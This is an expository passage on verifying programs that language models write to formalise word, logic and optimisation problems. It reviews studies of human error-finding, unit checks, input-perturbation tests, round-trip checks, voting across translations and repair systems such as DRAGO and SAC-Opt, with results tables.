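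The invented tax is easier to notice in the program, where it has its own line, than in the prose, where it reads like a normal end to a bill. The missing `max` is visible only in the program, because the prose chain covers a single customer who did exceed the allowance, so the case of a customer who stayed within it never comes up. A reader of the prose also has to check five calculations that the interpreter would do if there were a program.

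In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared four formats for presenting reasoning to 125 university students. Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school problems, nine of which contained a planted error, such as a wrong value, a faulty unit conversion or a missing step. One group read step-by-step reasoning in plain prose. The others saw the same reasoning as interactive prose, as code-like lines with a panel of variable values, or as a diagram. All three interactive formats had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

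| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Code beat plain prose, but it was no more than two points ahead of prose with the same visual aids, and that difference was not statistically significant. The benefit seems to come mainly from the layout. The second column is the better measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first, more than any group averaged. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for locating errors and for time, which is hardly possible, so its significance tests may be unreliable. Even so, it is easy to put the problem beside the solution and mark each quantity in one colour, and this works for programs as well as for prose.

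### Programs that leave out the working

Reading a program to find the mistake relies on the program containing the steps that lead to the answer. Al-Khalili and colleagues studied how often programs do. They collected Python programs from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2, all now well behind the best models. The problems came from ASDiv, a set of school word problems, with the simplest removed. Three of the models were also given problems from MATH500, a harder set that goes up to high-school competition questions. The researchers sorted the programs into six classes.

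| Class | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the mathematics, such as `math.lcm` |
| Primitive | Uses basic operations because the problem needs nothing more |
| From scratch | Writes out what a library function would have done |
| Brute force | Tries every candidate until one works |
| Disorganised | Strings together incoherent steps, often with undefined or unused variables |
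| No logic | Returns a result without the steps that lead to it |

Al-Khalili and colleagues regard the top three classes as grounded in mathematics and the bottom three as ungrounded. Two of them labelled 300 programs, all from ASDiv. They agreed little when they first tried to label whole programs, so they marked each line instead and used a simple rule to turn the marks into a class. On 50 programs that both labelled independently this way, they agreed on 93% of the lines and on the class of every program. They were judging the type of program, not whether it was correct, but the result suggests that reading line by line is more reliable than forming an overall impression.

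To classify the rest, they compared two automatic classifiers on labelled programs they had set aside. One was a decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to features such as the number of function calls, loops and unused variables. It matched the human label 81% of the time. The other was OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted with a description of each class, and it matched 73% of the time. The decision tree identified 68% of the "no logic" programs, while o3-mini identified only 37%, often because it classified lines that merely copied facts from the question as reasoning.

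The decision tree classified 7% of Qwen2.5's programs on ASDiv as ungrounded, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini, 26% for GPT-4, 29% for StarCoder2 and 43% for Llama 3.1. On MATH500, the share of library-call programs fell by half for all three models tested, while the shares of brute-force and "no logic" programs doubled. These changes are estimates, because none of the labelled programs used to train and test the judge came from MATH500.

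The ungrounded programs were not reliably less accurate:

| Model | ASDiv, library call | ASDiv, no logic | MATH500, library call | MATH500, no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5% | 85.7% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 63.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.5% | 100% | 48.6% | 62.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 48% | 61.5% | 10% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 35.7% | 57.5% | – | – |

The table shows that a reader can't reject a program just because the working is missing. It isn't evidence that skipping the working helps, because some of the percentages come from very few programs and models may skip it mainly on problems they find easy.

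Such a program is hard to audit even when its answer is right. Suppose the problem asks for the smallest number divisible by both 4 and 6, and the program consists of `return 12`. The 12 appears nowhere in the problem and the program shows no calculation, so the reader has to solve the problem to check it. A program that skips only part of the calculation causes the same trouble on a smaller scale. In one of Al-Khalili and colleagues' examples, two numbers add up to 12, one is twice the other, and the question asks for their greatest common divisor. The program sets `x = 4` and `y = 8` and then calls `math.gcd(x, y)`. The model solved the equations before it wrote any code, though the library call makes the program look rigorous. The annotators gave such lines a special mark, and any reader may find it useful to mark each constant that the problem doesn't supply and work it out independently.

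Al-Khalili and colleagues describe these answers as memorised, although a reader can't tell from the program alone whether the model recalled the number or calculated it first. Many of GPT-4o-mini's "no logic" programs for MATH500 worked out the answer in comments, so anyone checking them is checking reasoning written in prose, not code.

They also count brute-force programs as hard to verify, which seems too harsh. Here is one for the same problem:

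```python
for n in range(1, 100):
    if n % 4 == 0 and n % 6 == 0:
        print(n)
        break
```

The condition on the second line restates the problem almost word for word, and a constraint solver takes much the same kind of statement as input. A mistake is more likely in the range. With `range(100)`, the search would start at 0, which is divisible by both 4 and 6, and print 0. With `range(1, 10)`, it would print nothing. A reader has to check that the range includes the answer and excludes false ones, and for a competition problem that may take as much mathematics as solving it properly.

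### How well people find mistakes

In 2023, Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to read programs by OpenAI's Codex that had produced correct answers. Each program mixed code with comments that broke the problem into smaller questions. The sample included 100 programs each for maths word problems, robot plans and family relationships, and about 33 each for general knowledge, dates and sport. At least three people read each program, and the majority verdict counted, except for the planning programs, which the researchers rated themselves.

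| Type of problem | Judged fully correct |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 92.0% |
| Plans for a household robot | 94.0% |
| General-knowledge questions | 66.7% |
| Dates | 87.9% |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 100% |
| Family relationships | 88.0% |

Lucky answers help explain the low figure for general knowledge, where every question was true or false. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great after wrongly stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

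Lyu and colleagues then re-examined the rejections in the three areas with the lowest scores. For dates, 41.7% of the rejections were mistaken because the program was correct. Some readers wrongly thought that the code misused `relativedelta`, a Python tool for adding days or months to a date, and others complained that there was a better way to answer the question. For family relationships every rejection was mistaken, and for general knowledge 8.3% were. The numbers are small. The majority verdict went against only about four date programs, so the 41.7% presumably counts individual readers' verdicts. The mistakes suggest that it helps to look up the documentation for an unfamiliar function, and that a program may state the problem correctly even if its solution is inelegant.

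The study doesn't report how many of the accepted programs contained errors that readers had missed. Later experiments suggest that missed errors are the bigger problem. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

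One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept any repeats from the first list, so it would fail if that list contained the same item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake. A comment explaining the assertion didn't help overall. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to less accurate judgements than exact comments did, and made people more confident than no comment did. A reader should therefore check the code first and treat the model's comments as further claims to verify.

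Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud. Assertions tended to be easier when people could compare them with the description clause by clause, as in the reading procedure above. Participants relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong ones. When they judged an assertion incorrect, they had usually worked through an example that broke it. This doesn't prove that comparing clauses or working through examples improves judgements, since people may turn to intuition when an assertion is hard, but both methods are easy to adopt.

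The tendency to approve seems to be at least as strong with constraints. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people read formal rules for a team in a game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time, with three answers to choose from. People familiar with formal logic did better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the rules into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although many participants preferred it.

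Participants did especially badly when the rules allowed some losing plans, which is a form of under-constraint. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. A reader who did the same with the pallet program would miss the absent licence rule, because the constraints still allow a valid plan of two vans and one lorry. To find the fault, the reader has to look for a plan that the problem forbids but the program allows, such as two lorries.

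People also find faults more easily in code they know. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted small faults, such as numbers off by one and reversed conditions, in short Java programs and asked 35 people to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. In the unfamiliar code, 12.7% of the lines they marked as faulty were fine, compared with 2.4% in their own. Memory explains part of the gap, because people often recognised a change to something they had written. Someone who receives a finished program from a model has no such memory. The participants also knew there were faults to find, which readers normally don't. Ten of them admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially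 when they first produced it.

Even a careful reader can't find a mistake that depends on a rule missing from both the problem and the program, unless they already know the rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that broke conventions of a particular trade, such as an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 instead of the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how strongly the code suggested the convention. If the van firm had a minimum charge that the problem didn't mention, `hire_cost` could match every word of the problem and still produce the wrong bill, and the only way to find out would be to ask the firm.

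## Testing a program when the right answer is unknown

The usual way to test a program is to compare its output with a known answer. People who ask a model to translate a problem rarely know the answer, which is why they need the program. They can still check properties that every faithful translation must have. For example, the program's units must be consistent, and tightening a limit must never lead to a better plan.

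The test that takes the least work checks only units. Rerunning the program with different inputs takes slightly more work, and tests that require further translations from a model take the most. Any of these tests can flag a correct program, so a test's value depends on how many correct programs it flags as well as how many faulty ones.

### Units

A quantity's dimension is the kind of thing it measures, such as money, distance or time. Its scale is the size of the unit, such as pence or pounds. A program can get the dimension right and the scale wrong.

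The `hire_cost` program contained the line `extra_miles = miles - free_miles_per_day`. This line fails a dimension check because it subtracts miles per day from miles, and the mismatch shows that `free_miles_per_day` should have been multiplied by `days`. The data-centre program that added up yuan per hour also fails the check.

The line `rate_per_mile = 20` passes a dimension check even though the rate is in pence and the hire charge is in pounds. Money per mile times miles gives money, which the program can add to the hire charge. A check that also tracks scale will find the mismatch, provided the 20 is labelled as pence. If the model misread 20p as £20, it will probably label the number as pounds, and the bill of £2,580 will pass.

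Neither check can find `days = 3`, because three days and four days have the same dimension and the same scale.

| Mistake in the van-hire program | Dimension only | Dimension and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 100 miles a day from 520 miles | Fails | Fails |
| Adds pence to pounds, with correct labels | Passes | Fails |
| Counts Monday to Thursday as three days | Passes | Passes |
| Adds 20% VAT | Passes | Passes |

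Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2024), in *VerityMath*, trained models to write such checks into their programs. Each variable has a companion that records its units as powers, so a price per shirt has dollars to the power 1 and shirts to the power −1. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers. After each calculation, an `assert` line compares the units and stops the program if they don't match. For the faulty mileage line, the check would look like this:

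```python
miles_unit = Counter({"miles": 1})
free_miles_unit = Counter({"miles": 1, "days": -1})
assert miles_unit == free_miles_unit
```

One example is a 40% discount on two shirts at $30 each. An ordinary program calculated the discount on one shirt and subtracted it from the price of both, giving $48 instead of $36. The discount was in dollars per shirt and the price was in dollars, so a unit check would have stopped the program.

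The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo write programs with unit checks for the word problems in GSM8K, and kept those that gave the right answer. They then trained three small models on these programs and compared them with versions trained on ordinary programs.

| Model | Without unit checks | With unit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.4% | 46.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 63.1% | 54.2% |
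| Mistral (7B) | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The checks made every model less accurate, though Mistral lost only 2.2 points. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary programs, because the models had 6,877 of them to train on and only 4,480 with checks. But with 1,000 examples of each, Mistral still scored lower with the checks (56.0%) than without them (63.8%).

False alarms explain much of the drop in Mistral's score. The model sometimes wrote a correct calculation and then a faulty unit check, which stopped the program and counted as a wrong answer. This happened on 2.3% of the problems with a single unit and 8.0% of those with several units, the kind the checks were meant to help with. Overall, it affected about 4.7% of the test. If the interpreter had ignored the checks in those cases, Mistral would have scored about 73%, slightly more than it did with ordinary programs.

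These models were small, and a stronger one may write better checks. A false alarm also does less harm outside a benchmark, because someone can look at the line that failed and decide whether the calculation or the label is wrong.

### Changed inputs

Suppose the task is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* + *y* is at most 4, *x* is at most 3 and neither can be negative. The maximum is 11, at *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. A program that omits the limit on *x* returns 12, which looks just as plausible to someone who doesn't know the answer.

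Lowering the limit on *x* from 3 to 1 exposes the omission. The best plan is now *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, worth 9, but the faulty program still returns 12.

| Limit on *x* | Correct program | Program without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |

The tester doesn't need to know the figures for the correct program. It is suspicious enough that changing the limit made no difference.

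In this case, comparing the returned plan with the limits in the problem is an even easier test. The faulty program returns *x* = 4, which the problem does not allow. But a plan can obey a limit by chance. If *x* could be at most 5, a program without that limit would still return the correct answer, *x* = 4. Tightening the limit to 1 would still show that it is missing from the program.

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for optimization programs. A language model reads the problem and lists up to ten constraints that the program should contain, with the number that governs each. ReLoop then changes those numbers drastically, multiplying capacities by 0.001 and demands by 100, and reruns the program to measure how far the best value moves. If it moves by less than 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint is probably missing. It records a change of 5% to 30%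 as uncertain and takes no action. A larger change, or a report that no solution exists, counts as a pass. ReLoop tests for missing costs and revenues in the same way.

In the example above, ReLoop would cut the limit on *x* to 0.003. The correct program's best value would fall from 11 to about 8, a 27% drop that counts as uncertain. The faulty program's value wouldn't change, so that program would get a warning.

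A correct program's answer may not change under this test either. Suppose *x* can be at most 5 and *y* at most 2, with everything else the same. The best plan is *x* = 4 and *y* = 0, worth 12. Since *y* is already zero, its limit does not bind, meaning it has no effect on the best plan, and ReLoop can cut the limit to 0.002 without changing the answer. ReLoop would therefore warn that a rule is missing from a program that includes every rule.

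Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, suggest that ReLoop's 5% rule often flags correct models. Their reimplementation of the rule flagged 54.9% of 326 correct models and 86.8% of models from which they had removed a constraint. At these rates, if one model in five lacked a constraint and the rest were correct, only about 28% of the warnings would be genuine.

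Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, found almost the opposite. They had six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, write a mathematical formulation and a program for each of 3,034 problems. They then used a solver to prove which programs differed from their formulations. ReLoop flagged only 9.5% of the programs that differed and 0.4% of those that matched.

The two studies are hard to compare. Li and Hai applied the 5% rule directly to labelled quantities, whereas ReLoop uses a language model to choose what to test. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement between a model's formulation and its code. A warning would be right if a program matched its formulation but still misstated the problem. It seems safest to treat a warning as a reason to check the code for the constraint, and a pass as weak evidence that the constraint is there.

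One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a faulty program can pass. The problem is to choose how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. The formulation requires at least as many planes as boats, but the program requires at least as many boats as planes. The best plan under either rule is to make 89 trains and nothing else, for a profit of 623, which is the benchmark's answer. ReLoop passed the program. If the profit on boats had been raised enough, the two rules would have produced different best plans.

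Lian and colleagues found that having a model repair the program after each warning from their tests improved accuracy on one benchmark but not on a harder set of problems. On 203 problems from the MAMO-ComplexLP benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 75.4% to 79.8%, with eleven wrong answers becoming right and two right answers becoming wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 60.6% to 62.6%. On 190 harder retail-planning problems, where many constraints interact, strict accuracy stayed at 31.1% for Claude and 5.8% for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute this to mistakes in the programs' overall structure, because programs with such mistakes can still respond plausibly to changes.

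### Predicting how the answer should change

A tester can avoid false alarms by checking only for effects that every correct program must show. Li and Hai built a set of such tests. For instance, raising a capacity can't make the best plan worse, and raising a requirement can't make it better. If the aim is to minimise cost and all costs come from meeting requirements, setting every requirement to zero must bring the cost to zero.

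These tests flagged none of the 326 correct models, and checking a model took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds. But without a reference model, they found only 29.2% of the planted errors and none of the omitted constraints. The tests can't distinguish a missing constraint from one that doesn't bind, because tightening either leaves the answer unchanged. A test that never flags non-binding constraints will therefore also miss omitted ones, unless the tester knows that the constraint should affect the answer.

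Someone who understands the problem can often find inputs for which a missing rule must change the answer. If the firm in the pallet problem had no vans, it could use only the one lorry it has a licensed driver for, which carries 5 of the 10 pallets. A correct program must then report that there is no solution, but a program without the licence rule would return two lorries, for £140.

Tests that check only the direction of a change also miss errors of scale. If a program reads 20p as £20, raising the mileage rate still raises the bill. For a simple calculation, the tester can predict the exact change. One more mile beyond the allowance must add 20p to the van bill, but the faulty program adds £20. Changing the mileage won't reveal that `days = 3` is wrong, but if the program calculates the days from dates, testing a hire for Monday alone might expose the error by producing a bill for zero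 days.

For larger problems, Li and Hai swap all the numbers belonging to two interchangeable items. Suppose product A earns £3 a unit with a limit of 3 units, product B earns £2 a unit with a limit of 2, and the factory can make 4 units in all. The best profit is £11, and it must stay £11 when A and B exchange their prices and limits. A program that makes B's price ten times too high returns £46 before the swap and £92 after it. In their experiment, this kind of test found 39% of tenfold errors in a single number, while the other tests found almost none.

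They also compared their tests with language models that read each problem and its translation and judged whether the translation was correct. The comparison used 132 faulty translations and 60 correct ones.

| Test | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| ReLoop's 5% rule | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, five votes | 93.2% | 11.7% |

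The 0% follows from the choice of correct models, because they had all already passed Li and Hai's tests. The result for DeepSeek-V4-flash is impressive, and asking a strong language model for a second opinion is easy. But the researchers made the faulty models by altering correct ones. A judge may find it harder to notice a misreading that language models tend to make, because it may misread the problem the same way.

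### The round-trip check

A round-trip check looks for changes of meaning by translating a program back into words and then formalizing those words again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into logic, using a fixed vocabulary for vehicles, animals, permits and so on.
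2. A separate call, which sees the logic but not the original rule, translates it back into words.
3. A third call translates those words into logic.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two logical versions disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent and the rule passes.

The last step is a proof of equivalence, which took the solver less than a second for each pair of versions. No such method works for all Python programs, so a tester would normally have to run both versions on many inputs and compare the results.

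When a rule failed, Amrollahi and colleagues tried three kinds of repair, with up to three attempts each. They repaired a step chosen at random, started the whole round trip again, or had a model diagnose which step had gone wrong and repaired that one. After a repair, they redid any later steps. The table gives the share of rules that passed.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
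|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Claude did best with diagnosis, although the method's small advantage over starting again on the wildlife rules disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. GPT-5.2 did better by starting again because it was poor at diagnosis. It identified the first step as the faulty one in 83% of its attempts on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Its prompt included an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first failure, and without that instruction it picked the first step far less often. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7% of traffic rules and 94.7% of wildlife rules passed.

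A user would keep the translation from the first step, which repairs to the second or third step don't change. When diagnosing traffic rules, Claude traced the error to the first step only 25% of the time. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% may therefore come from repairs that improved the round trip without changing the original translation.

A small human check supports this. One of the researchers, who didn't know which rules had passed, compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. A pass was a good sign in this sample, but most of the failures were false alarms. Exceptions can cause false alarms. The first translation may express an exception correctly, but the wording in the second step may turn it into a positive rule, so that the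 third step formalizes the opposite of the original.

The full set of rules gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. A small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Before any repair, it classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 15.1% of the rules that passed and 24.1% of those that failed. This model is unreliable on legal text.

The check can also miss errors in the first translation, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If that translation drops a condition, the back-translation and the second formalization will probably omit it too, and the two logical versions will agree because both are wrong in the same way. In the pallet problem, a round trip would pass a program without the licence rule as long as every later step was accurate.

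Comparing a model's mathematical formulation with its code has the same limitation. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to choose tour packages at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The formulation and the code both omitted the quality standards, so the best plan under either was to buy nothing. The code contained a capacity limit that the formulation lacked. Adding this limit to the formulation made the two match, but the lowest cost was still zero instead of the correct 16,300.

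Finding an omission like this requires comparing the back-translation with the original problem, which a person can do without reading any code. *SAC-Opt* (2026) automates the comparison for optimization programs. It reconstructs the meaning of each part from the code and corrects the parts that don't match the problem, which raised average accuracy by 7.7% on seven sets of problems.

### Comparing several translations

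Another approach is to translate the problem several times and check whether the programs give the same answer. Each translation starts from the original wording, so one program may include a condition that another omits.

PROVE, a method from 2024, used a limited form of this idea. A model solved a maths problem several times in prose and turned each solution into a program. PROVE discarded any solution whose program gave a different answer, then took a majority vote among the rest. This catches arithmetic slips, but a program made from a prose solution tends to repeat any misreading of the problem in that solution. For instance, a program based on the faulty bakery solution would also print 62.

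*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets more varied translations of logic problems by having a model first draft several plans in words. Each plan describes the quantities in the problem and how to express every clue. The model then writes one program per plan, with up to two rounds of repair if the program doesn't run. A solver tests every possible answer against each program. Draft-and-Prune discards programs that accept no answer or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the remaining programs' answers.

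Discarding these programs removes many misformalizations, because each question has exactly one correct answer. If a question asks which of five arrangements could be true, leaving out a clue enlarges the feasible set, so the program may accept several. If the question asks what must be true, the same omission may make the program accept none of the answers. A reversed clue can still go undetected if it leaves a single, wrong answer. The test also needs a fixed list of answers, which the pallet problem doesn't have.

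On AR-LSAT, hard puzzles from the American law-school admission test, Draft-and-Prune scored 78.4% with GPT-4. The best earlier method based on formal translation scored 53.3%, and LINC, which also takes a vote among several translations, scored 37.8%. On ProofWriter, which has simpler deduction problems, LINC and Draft-and-Prune both scored 98.3%. Voting seems to be enough when most translations are correct, but harder problems seem to need a step that removes bad translations first.

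Agreement between translations is more trustworthy when they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two translations are each wrong on 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of problems (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In the worst case, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of problems and 5.9% of the agreed answers (4/68) are wrong. This share is usually lower when the answer is a number, because different mistakes seldom produce the same number.

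Now suppose that half of each translation's errors are shared and identical. On 10% of problems, both give the same wrong answer. Each also makes a mistake of its own on another 10%, and if these fall on different problems, both are right on the remaining 70%. They agree on 80% of problems, and 10/80 of the agreed answers, or 12.5%, are wrong. In general, if each translation has error rate *e* and a share *s* of those errors is common to both, the wrong share of agreed answers is

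*se* / (1 − 2*e* + 2*se*),

again assuming that the other errors fall on different problems. If every error is shared, this equals *e*, and the second translation adds nothing.

Shared errors are likely. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, models from three companies tended to fail on the same problems. Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot test with four leading models. Their retail problems specify which product can substitute for which, and the models reversed the direction about 35% of the time. These findings make independence a poor assumption, even for translations by different models, but they don't give a value for *s*, because models that fail on the same problem don't always give the same wrong answer.

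Extra translations by one model also can't help when all of them are wrong, whatever method is used to choose between them. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B translate each problem in a benchmark called NL4OPT eight times. A single translation was right on 35.1% of problems, and a majority vote was right on 39.3%. On 49.4% of problems, none of the eight translations gave the right answer.

Two programs can also return the same answer while representing different problems. Zhang and colleagues removed constraints from thousands of optimization models and kept the 2,619 cases in which this provably changed the problem. In 53.5% of them, comparing the best values before and after did not reveal the change. Translations are therefore worth comparing on several inputs. With 11 pallets to move, programs with and without the licence rule both return £160, but with 10 pallets the program without it returns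 £140.

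## Repairing a wrong translation and preventing the next one

Once a reader or a test has shown that a program is wrong, the model that wrote it is usually asked to correct it. The most common method is to run the program, send any error message to the model and ask for a new version. This works well for crashes. If a MiniZinc program misspells `lorries`, the message gives the line and the unknown name, which is usually enough for the model to fix it.

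The pallet program without its licence rule produces no error message. Its remaining constraints are consistent, so the solver reports two lorries as the optimal plan. A repair loop that depends on error messages therefore stops without correcting the program.

Some misformalizations do trigger an error message. The version of the program that required exactly 10 spaces had no solution, and the solver reported this. But the message doesn't show which constraint is wrong, and the model can make it disappear by deleting any constraint involved in the conflict. If the model deletes the licence rule, the program is still wrong but no longer produces a message.

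### What error messages can repair

Wang and colleagues allowed up to four revisions of each program. Their checks never tested whether an answer was correct. They used about 4,500 instances to compare the first version that worked on a small instance with the final version.

| Form of program and prompt | First working version | Final version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, asked for correctness | 40.3% | 41.8% | +1.5 |
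| Python, asked for speed too | 43.1% | 42.9% | −0.2 |
| Python with OR-Tools, asked for correctness | 43.5% | 47.1% | +3.5 |
| Python with OR-Tools, asked for speed too | 45.4% | 46.8% | +1.4 |

Almost all the gains came from instances on which the earlier version had crashed or returned output in the wrong form. In the row with a loss, the final programs solved 89 instances that the first versions had not, but failed on 99 that the first versions had solved. The table starts from programs that had already run at least once, so it understates the value of error messages, but it does show that they add little after that point.

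Vaccarino and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure more directly, by allowing repairs only when a program failed to run. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points in constraint solving, where most of the wrong programs didn't run, but didn't change in logic and planning, where nearly all of the wrong programs ran.

Asking the model to reconsider its work helps a little in correcting programs that misstate the problem. On IndustryOR, a set of realistic planning problems, Zhou and colleagues gave a model three rounds of reflection. It corrected 66.7% of the programs that had crashed or had no solution, but only 21.4% of those that had run and given a wrong answer. The cleaned version of this benchmark has 42 problems, so both percentages are probably based on very few programs. Across their seven benchmarks, reflection raised accuracy on three, lowered it on three and made no difference on one.

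*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) states that error messages address only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The origin of this estimate is unclear. The paper cites *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), but that survey contains no such figure. The survey's error rates, from at least 8% to at least 54%, are shares of benchmark problems that are faulty. No single range would fit every kind of problem anyway, since the share of wrong programs that failed to run in Vaccarino and colleagues' sample varied from zero in planning to 61% in constraint solving.

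### Fixed checks in place of the model's opinion

To repair a program that runs, the model needs some evidence about its meaning. Vaccarino and colleagues get this from ordinary software. Their system, DRAGO, works as follows:

1. A model translates the problem, and a solver runs the result.
2. Fixed rules check the program without calling a model or consulting the right answer.
3. If a rule finds a serious fault, the model receives a description of it, with the evidence and the part of the program affected, and rewrites the program.
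4. DRAGO keeps the new version only if it runs and has fewer serious faults than the old one.

Some of the rules check that the program declares the right names and types. Others run the solver again to trace a symptom to its cause. For instance, if a MiniZinc program has no solution, DRAGO removes blocks of constraints in turn to find the ones that conflict. A third group compares the program with the problem's wording and can flag a quantity that the problem treats as countable but the program declares as continuous, which is the mistake that produced the answer of one and two-thirds vans.

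The last step also guards against repairs that merely weaken the program. DRAGO rejects a rewrite that improves the objective value by loosening the constraints. In logic problems, if a rewrite changes the answer from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", DRAGO usually also requires a fresh translation to give the same answer.

The experiments covered four models and five benchmarks, with one round of repair. On average, DRAGO raised accuracy by 12.9 points over the unrepaired programs and by 8.7 points over a method in which the model reviewed its own program. The gain over no repair averaged about 8 points in logic, 22 in constraint solving and 3 in planning. Roughly half the gain in constraint solving came from ordinary error messages. Planning had less room for improvement because misprinted problems limited the score to at most 80.7%.

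DRAGO's biggest advantage over self-review is that it does less damage. Self-review broke 11.8% of the programs that had been correct, and DRAGO broke 1.3%. Suppose a share *a* of programs is correct at the start, and a repair method fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. Accuracy changes by

*f*(1 − *a*) − *ba*,

so the method helps only if *f* is greater than *ba*/(1 − *a*). If 80% of programs start out correct, self-review must fix more than 47% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy, while DRAGO needs to fix only about 5%. If 95% start out correct and self-review still breaks 11.8% of them, it lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong program. Repair methods that helped weaker models may therefore harm better ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its own planning programs, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.3%.

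Self-review does so much damage because it flags almost everything. In tests on logic problems with two Claude models, it flagged every wrong program and 90.6% of the correct ones. DRAGO's rules flagged 95.3% of the wrong programs and 42.6% of the correct ones. Many of DRAGO's false alarms probably come from a rule that flags any answer of "uncertain", which is the right answer to more than a third of the questions. The acceptance step makes up for this by rejecting 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have broken a correct program.

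The same acceptance step, which can block a bad rewrite but doesn't help find the error in the translation, raised the accuracy of self-review by only 1.1 points on average.

DRAGO's main weakness, which Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge, is in detecting omitted constraints. The pallet program without the licence rule still declares its variables properly, has a solution and uses whole vans, so DRAGO's rules would flag nothing. This gap is serious because omissions were the largest group of errors in the audit by Wang and colleagues. DRAGO also needs separate rules for each formal language, written by people who have studied how translations into it go wrong.

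### Comparing each constraint with its sentence

*SAC-Opt* makes omissions less likely by listing the constraints before writing any code. A model extracts the quantities, the objective and the constraints from the problem, writing each constraint as a separate sentence. It then writes a separate piece of code for each sentence. In another call, the model describes each piece of code in words, and in a further call it judges whether that description matches the original sentence. If it doesn't, the model rewrites only that piece, and the comparison can repeat up to five times. At the end, the model uses error messages to fix anything that stops the assembled program from running.

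For the pallet problem, the list should include a sentence such as "The firm can use at most one lorry". If the model writes `lorries >= 1`, the description will read "at least one lorry", and the mismatch triggers a rewrite of that line. The line for the 10 pallets stays unchanged, which limits the damage from a bad repair.

SAC-Opt's reported average gain of 7.7 points is over the best rival system on each of seven benchmarks. Comparing its own results with and without the correction step is more informative about repair. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the step raised accuracy by 8.5 points on average and by 15.8 points on ComplexLP (from 63.8% to 79.6%). Removing the error-message stage instead lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on average. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the correction step added 5.6 points.

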